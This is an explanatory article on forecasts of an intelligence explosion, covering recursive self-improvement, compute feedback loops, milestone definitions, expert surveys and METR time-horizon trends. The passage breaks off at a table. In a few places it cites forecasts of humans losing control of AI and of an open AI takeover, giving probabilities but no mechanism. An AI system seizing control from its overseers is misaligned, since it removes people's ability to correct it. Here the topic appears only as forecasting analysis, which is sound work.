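# Timelines to an intelligence explosion: the estimates and why they differ

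## What an intelligence explosion is and which event a forecast dates

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates as a result. Each better system speeds up the research that produces the next one, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some writers use the term only for the stage at which humans no longer take part. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability.

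The speed at which progress counts as an intelligence explosion is somewhat arbitrary. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set no threshold. They would even count a case in which AI replaces the human researchers and progress jumps to a much higher speed, then stays there.

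### Good's argument and Vinge's date

The argument goes back to a 1965 chapter by the mathematician I. J. Good, which later writers date to 1966. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

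A machine that can design a better machine sets off an intelligence explosion only if the added intelligence makes up for the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, progress slows and eventually stops, even though every machine is better than its maker. Good held that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but much of the present dispute is about whether this condition holds. He also assumed a more capable machine than the argument needs. A system that excelled at AI research and was mediocre at everything else could start the process just as well, and it might arrive years earlier.

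Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its best-known date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good's argument and his forecast that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speed would bring a similar jump, and that they would solve the problem of designing their own successors.

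Vinge also described how an intelligence explosion could fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and performance would level off after computers had become very powerful.

### Three loops, fast and slow

Davidson and colleagues divide what Good and Vinge treated as one activity, "designing better machines", into three feedback loops. The loops run at very different speeds, so the distinction affects forecast dates. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and methods used to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies, which yields better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, which yields more chips.

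The loops all increase effective compute, which is the physical computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The software loop does this by making the algorithms more efficient, and the chip loops by adding physical computing power. A developer that doubles its chips and finds algorithms that get the same result with a third of the computation has six times as much effective compute as before.

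Estimates by Davidson and colleagues for each loop:

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% | – | About 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% | About 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
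| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 90% | A further 10^5-fold, and 10^9-fold beyond that with all of the sun's energy |

The delay in the second column is the main part of what forecasters call generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to close first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. Chip designers, by contrast, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test ideas in the physical world.

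The loops lower in the table are slower but have higher odds. Robots that can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, double their output whenever their number doubles, unless raw materials run short. The case for the last loop is therefore the most secure, though that loop would also take the longest to arrive. A forecaster can think that software alone won't produce an explosion and still expect a later, more gradual one. All these percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war, so Davidson and colleagues say the true odds are lower. The figures for physical limits are the most speculative. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. At that rate, the software loop alone has room for about four more such jumps, but nobody knows whether the rate holds so far outside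 the observed range.

A software intelligence explosion runs on the software loop alone, with the stock of hardware roughly fixed. Most forecasts with dates in the next few years are about this kind of explosion.

### The milestones in order

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), produced the most widely used set of milestones leading to such an explosion.

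The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than the AI. A company could therefore reach this milestone and still employ engineers for the tenth of the work that its AI gets wrong. About eight months earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described the AC as a system that replaces the entire coding staff, a stricter test that AI would meet later. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used a "superhuman coder", which is stricter in another way because it must work at thirty times the speed of the company's best engineer.

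The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which point the software loop can run without people. Besides coding, research requires choosing the direction, picking the experiments and drawing the right lesson from the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

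Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but each forecast defines it differently, and the definition can affect the date more than any other factor. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. AGI falls near the SAR in the sequence of events, but either could come first. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and would give a large competitive advantage to whoever automates it. But a system could match ordinary skilled staff across the economy and still lack the best researchers' taste, in which case AGI would come first.

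Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable still. The AI Futures Project sets the threshold for ASI at the point where AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has a way to measure these gaps, so the definition is better for conveying roughly how capable ASI would be than for testing whether a system qualifies.

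Forecasters commonly use two measures to track AI systems' progress towards these milestones. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human four hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version, the AECI. Neither time horizon nor the ECI defines a milestone, so forecasters have to judge, for example, what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The original AI Futures Model converted that judgement into an amount of effective compute and then estimated when a company would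 reach it.

### One future, many dates

In this hypothetical, everyone knows in advance what will happen at one AI developer over the next decade. In March 2028, its managers realise they would rather lose all their software engineers than their AI tools. By June 2029, they would choose their AI systems over the best human research team in the world. In early 2030, the company's models match skilled staff at most office work. In December of that year they overtake the top experts in nearly every field, and in 2032 they are superintelligent by anyone's definition. Hospitals, factories and economic growth change little until 2035, because construction, trials and permits take time.

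Five people who agree on everything in this history may still give five different dates for when "it" happens (2028, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2035), because each takes "it" to mean a different event.

The start of the explosion is no easier to date. Suppose AI makes the company's progress one and a half times as fast in 2028, three times as fast in 2029 and ten times as fast in 2030. A forecaster who looks for the first acceleration caused by AI will say 2028 or earlier, while one who wants a year of progress to fit into five weeks will say 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that RSI has no single starting moment but finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has begun in earnest. By then, humans are increasingly out of the loop, and the pace is rising and should be expected to keep rising through what would previously have been many years of progress. He also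 lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the first large effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and an open takeover by AI.

The choice of milestone matters more when takeoff is slower. If getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes eight months, the first four milestones fall within one or two calendar years, and only the one that requires hospitals and factories to change has a clearly different date. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than one year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. By his estimates, there is a 40% chance that the choice of milestone alone moves a forecast date by three years or more.

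### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads her confidence over all the years in which the event might happen, which gives a probability distribution instead of a single year. The median is the year for which she thinks the event is as likely to come before it as to come later or never. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the date before which she thinks the event has a one in ten chance of happening.

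In December 2025, for example, Lifland put the 10th percentile for the automation of coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085, though he has since revised this forecast. His median is only five years after his 10th percentile, but more than fifty years before his 90th. Distributions of this sort are nearly always skewed toward later dates, because an event cannot happen before today but can be delayed indefinitely. A headline that reports only "2032" leaves out the real chance that it happens in 2027 or in the 2080s.

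The skew toward later years also makes the median later than the most likely year. One year can be more likely than any other even when most of the probability falls after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario with 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later, and they afterwards added a note to clear up the confusion between the two.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Asking for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year is logically the same as asking for the year at a fixed probability, but according to the AI Futures Project, the 2023 survey found very large differences between respondents' answers to the two versions.

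A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else holds. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecaster might give 60% on that assumption, think a slowdown 25% likely, and give only 10% if one came. Her unconditional forecast would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, which is below even odds although her view of the technology hasn't changed. Conditions can also concern the technology itself. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Tom Davidson yields superintelligence in around a year if the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself. Whether it can is a separate and harder question, which the one-year figure doesn't address.

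### The argument in four premises

Good's gap can now be filled in. For AI research to feed on itself until progress accelerates sharply, four things have to be true:

1. AI will come to do most AI research.
2. This will speed AI progress up.
3. Diminishing returns will not cancel the gain.
4. Neither scarce compute nor the tasks left to humans will cap it.

Chan and colleagues have written the fullest current statement of this argument. Their paper appeared in September 2026 and has twenty-two authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tom Davidson is also an author, so the paper is not an independent check on his earlier work. Several of the others work for companies that are trying to bring about what the paper describes. The paper covers only the software loop.

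They conclude that AI systems are on track to do most research work within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also give one tentative date, mid-2028, by which AI will handle research projects that take a human months if the recent trend in time horizons continues.

They expect a substantial speed-up but leave its size and duration open. Their main support is an estimate of how many researchers' work AI could do. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, one human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of twenty million researchers. The authors allow a factor of ten either way and speak of "at least millions", compared with the thousands employed by the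 leading companies. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. The AI researchers would need computers for their experiments and might duplicate one another's work, so progress cannot be assumed to speed up in proportion to their number. The authors also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's human researchers, so a large increase should speed it up to some extent.

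Chan and colleagues find that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they call the data limited and the models stylised. Their conclusion depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research.

They find the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers have to test ideas, and if the tests must grow in step with the largest training runs, a software explosion looks impossible on the little data there is. If small experiments can reliably show what will work at large scale, compute is less of an obstacle. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they can. The authors have only indirect, theoretical evidence that tasks that resist automation need not prevent an explosion if automation of other tasks advances quickly enough, and they have no measurements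 of which tasks will resist.

Chan and colleagues name two further frictions that apply to all four premises. The first is that training data may run short, though less so in AI research, where a system can try a change and see at once whether it helped, than in a field like biology, where feedback is slow and costly. The second is that some steps take time. A training run can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much developers could shorten the cycle.

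They conclude that a software explosion has "a coherent pathway" consistent with the existing evidence, but they do not call the explosion likely or give a year for it. They also judge that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would set one off, although newer systems were probably getting close.

Because the argument needs all four premises, small differences in confidence about each one compound. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with 41% for the conclusion, compared with 81% for a forecaster who gives each 95%. The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If AI takes longer to learn research, the whole sequence happens later but is otherwise unchanged. If diminishing returns are too strong, automation brings a burst of progress that then fades. If compute is the obstacle, the software feedback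 loop has to wait for more and better chips, and any explosion is limited by how fast factories can make them.

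## What forecasters currently say

Most of the forecasts that place an intelligence explosion within the next two years date from November 2026. On 5 November METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones calls the report the most influential new evidence in the debate. Several prominent forecasters published new dates over the next three weeks. The big surveys predate the report (the latest closed in May 2026, and the largest dates from October 2023), so part of the gap between "2027" and "2047" comes from what people knew when they answered.

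### The November forecasts

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that they all think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest dates, had given a SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. The new dates are based on extrapolations of several recent trends and on the runs of the group's simulation that match METR's finding. The forecasters warn that they wrote in haste and may have made modelling errors.

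Together the two figures imply a fast takeoff. TED-AI would also beat top experts at AI research, so it can hardly come before a SAR. If TED-AI has at least a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then in at least 35% of the futures where a SAR arrives that year, TED-AI must follow within months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a running commentary on AI, disagrees only slightly. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he also thinks anyone who gives it no real chance is clearly mistaken.

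Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then compress so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He bases this on AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and expects the same in AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls the idea that today's models can do nearly all office work "totally wrong" and says they are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

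Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, has given separate estimates for three events. He is quoted as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" to superintelligence within one year if development does not slow (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His estimate for humans losing control of AI within that year is lower, though still well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. News reports also attribute even odds to him, but that figure is for an AI takeover at any time if developers build the technology as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that these numbers are subjective opinions, not based on a quantitative model or comparable past cases. He sits on the board of the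 OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself.

These forecasters influence one another and rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single reason for their new dates, and Christiano and Patel both cite it. Patel also credits Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with help on his essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their dates independently. Anthropic also redacted the most important data in the report, so outsiders cannot check the finding that changed many of these dates. *Mother Jones* describes the forecasters as a small world, and says that even within it most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

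### Company forecasts and targets

Leaders of AI companies gave similar dates before the METR report appeared. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave recursive self-improvement a 60% chance by the end of 2028. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) lists his forecast among the news of early May. The news site The Decoder reported that month that Clark meant an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement, and that he gave this about a 30% chance by 2027. Clark's definition is stricter than that of a SAR, since a company with a SAR could still have people approve the experiments.

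Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years and expected it within a few years, possibly in 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This is a target rather than a forecast, and managers may deliberately choose an ambitious target that they don't expect to meet comfortably.

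Company leaders have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, but Todd (2026) found that their recent forecasts were only a little too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that most other groups had expected too little.

### Doubters, with and without dates

The best-known doubters seldom name a year. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He objects to the method, so he could still expect human-level AI fairly soon if researchers found another one. That same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, disputed in the newspaper Expansión that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which leaves open when AGI might arrive.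 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more specific about timing and told Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam challenges the evidence behind the early dates. He checks forecasts of how long a task AI can complete against records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published the same detail. The November forecasters relied heavily on what METR saw inside Anthropic, so the two camps are partly describing different companies.

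Ege Erdil, a skeptical forecaster formerly at Epoch AI, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil gives around a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

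### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Early waves of the survey included 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters (people with highly accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

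The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but only half of all film editors would not count as AGI.

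The institute then asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. It also asked in which year this would happen if it did, and the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the expert figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the year of even odds to the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

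The panel forecasts the date of a vote, and experts may still be arguing about whether a system qualifies long after it exists. The institute has misreported a forecast of a vote before. In an earlier wave, it described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panellists would say that each matched reality best. The average expert said 23% for the rapid-progress scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities, since a panellist could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute then corrected its report. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for a probability, but it is still the probability that a vote will turn out a certain way.

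None of these questions is about when an explosion will begin. The closest is about AI's effect on society by 2040, which the Forecasting Research Institute measures on a ten-level scale of technological importance. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture and 11% to the highest level, comparable to the rise of humans. They evidently see a real chance of enormous change well before 2050, although such change could come without AI improving AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is designed around the explosion mechanism, but its questions cover AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres, which are indirect signs of an explosion.

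Median forecasts were much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. As of 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The first requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and a video game. The second adds assembling a model car and a long conversation in which expert questioners try to expose the system as a machine. A system could pass these tests and still be worse than most professionals at their jobs.

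### Every task or every occupation

The largest survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which repeats nearly all the questions from the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one group dominated the results, but people with strong views about the future may still have been more likely to reply.

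AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two descriptions of full automation. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to consider feasibility, not adoption, assume that science continues without major disruption, and ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury.

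AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the results, the average curves reach these levels in the following years:

| Description | 10% chance | 50% chance | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

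The 69-year gap at even odds is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task could do all of a nurse's job, including taking blood, reading the chart, choosing the dose and noticing that the patient is frightened. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Differences between the groups' members cannot plausibly explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned people at random and the groups were large.

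One likely cause is that AI Impacts first asked the occupations group about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and about a job that would be among the last to be automated. These respondents had just been thinking about the hardest cases, whereas "every task" more easily brings to mind short, separate pieces of work, the kind AI already does well. The result shows that many AI researchers have no settled date in mind, though not which answer is closer to the truth. It also shows that a headline giving 2047 as "what AI researchers expect" relies on the answer to only one of two nearly equivalent questions.

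### From human-level AI to an explosion

A forecast of an intelligence explosion needs both a date for AGI and an estimate of what happens next. Researchers have collected such estimates for over a decade. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of 170 people from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, would arrive by about 2040 to 2050. If it did arrive, the median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within thirty.

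AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses from researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences. Respondents judged how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer was "about even chance", and 54% of respondents chose that answer or a higher one. The 2023 survey's results were similar, with a slim majority again at even odds or above.

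The same researchers were much more cautious about speed. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level AI, and 60% within thirty years. These views are compatible because the explosion argument allows more than two years and concerns the rate of technological progress, whereas the question about professions concerns how good AI is by a certain date. The argument also covers technology in general, so agreement with it is only weak evidence that software improvements alone would be enough.

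Scott Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, forecasts AGI and superintelligence separately. His June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the gap between AGI and a superintelligence that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than two years, 50% that it is less than ten, and 75% that it is less than fifty. His 25% for a gap of less than two years is higher than the surveys' 10%, but he also leaves a 25% chance that the gap is fifty years or more.

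### The estimates side by side

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Forecast made | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027 | 10 November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026 | Later if developers or governments slow progress |
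| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 | Development does not slow |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | 13 November 2026 | – |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | 13 November 2026 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Explosion that yields AI above any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 | – |
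| Ege Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 | – |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | – |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor without humans | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | September 2026 | A target |
| Dario Amodei | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, probably within a few | February 2026 | – |
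| Scott Alexander | AGI | Median 2034 | June 2026 | – |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | July 2026 | Passes a fixed set of tests |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | July 2026 | Passes harder tests, one of them physical |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by agreement of the panel | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
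| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, by agreement of the panel | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| AI Impacts | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away | Before October 2026 | – |
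| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI | No date | September 2026 | Not through large language models |
| Gary Marcus | AGI | No date | September 2026 | Denies that GPT-6 Astra qualifies |

### The same estimates by event

The dates in this table run from 2027 to 2116. Grouping them by event gives much narrower ranges for some events than for others:

| Event | Estimates | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|
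| AI takes over AI research | Lifland and colleagues, Mowshowitz, Patel, Clark, OpenAI's target | Between 2027 and about the end of 2028 |
| AI surpasses top experts in nearly every field | Lifland and colleagues, Christiano, Patel, Kokotajlo, Erdil, Amodei | From about 20% to over 50% before 2029 |
| AGI, under various definitions | Metaculus's harder question, Alexander, Karpathy, Forecasting Research Institute | From 2032 to the later 2050s |
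| AI can do all human work | Erdil, AI Impacts | From 2040 to 2047 for tasks, or to 2116 for occupations |

Forecasts of automated AI research agree closely partly because of who makes them. People who think it is far away rarely publish a date for it, and the large panels' median dates are for broader events. Mowshowitz also differs from Lifland and colleagues by less than their wording suggests, since a forecaster at 45% and one at 60% both regard 2027 as a serious possibility.

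For AGI, the definitions account for part of the 25-year range. Metaculus's tests are easier than outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation, so its date should be earlier. But definitions cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the FRI panel. TED-AI must beat top experts, while FRI's AGI only has to beat nine in ten professionals, so on skill alone FRI's AGI should come first. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI at least a 35% chance before 2028, and the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel also requires the system to be on sale, be affordable and win a vote, which could add some years, though hardly a decade. Some of the gap may also arise because the panel answered six months before the METR report, and because Lifland and colleagues set aside the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The rest is disagreement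 about how AI will develop.

Kokotajlo and Erdil answered at the same time and about the same event, so neither definitions nor timing can explain the difference between them. Their headline dates are thirteen years apart, with superintelligence in 2027 for Kokotajlo and full automation in 2040 for Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029, within about two years, at more than 50%. Erdil puts it at about 20%, which is compatible with his later median. Patel reports that both men regard the difference in their probabilities as not huge.

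## Extrapolating capability trends to a date

Most estimates of when AI will do most AI research (the first premise) extrapolate a trend. The forecaster picks a measure of AI capability that has risen steadily, decides what level would amount to automating AI research, and extends the trend line to that level. This requires no theory of how AI systems work, but the forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and use judgement to choose the level.

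### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon. To construct it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Human professionals attempted the tasks, and the researchers used the time that successful attempts took as each task's length. They then recorded how often each AI agent succeeded at the same tasks.

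Next they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve amounts to a simple rule for the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 33% chance at a 32-hour task (odds of 1 to 2).

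Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the leading models fall close to a straight line, so the horizon has doubled at a fairly steady rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some of these horizons: about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

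### Competing doubling times

Published doubling times range from about three months to seven, mostly because forecasters measure the trend from different starting years. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over the six years to 2025. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt got a similar long-run figure of 210 days, but 185 days for 2024 alone and 135 for 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In January 2026, after revising its set of tasks, METR (2026) reported 131 days for the trend from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. METR corrected its modelling in March and cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. Its November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news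 site The Information.

Fitting a trend to a longer period reduces noise because it includes more models, but a shorter period gives more weight to whatever drives progress now. Epoch AI also found a recent acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A forecaster who attributes the acceleration to a one-off expansion of this training will expect the doubling time to lengthen again.

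### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster counts AI research as automated once an AI has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person a working year, about 2,000 hours. In March 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had even odds on tasks of 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, which last 20 months at 89 days each, 28 months at four months each and 49 months at seven months each. With the same start and target, the forecast date is therefore near the end of 2027, in mid-2028 or in the spring of 2030, depending on the doubling time.

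The table repeats the calculation for other targets:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
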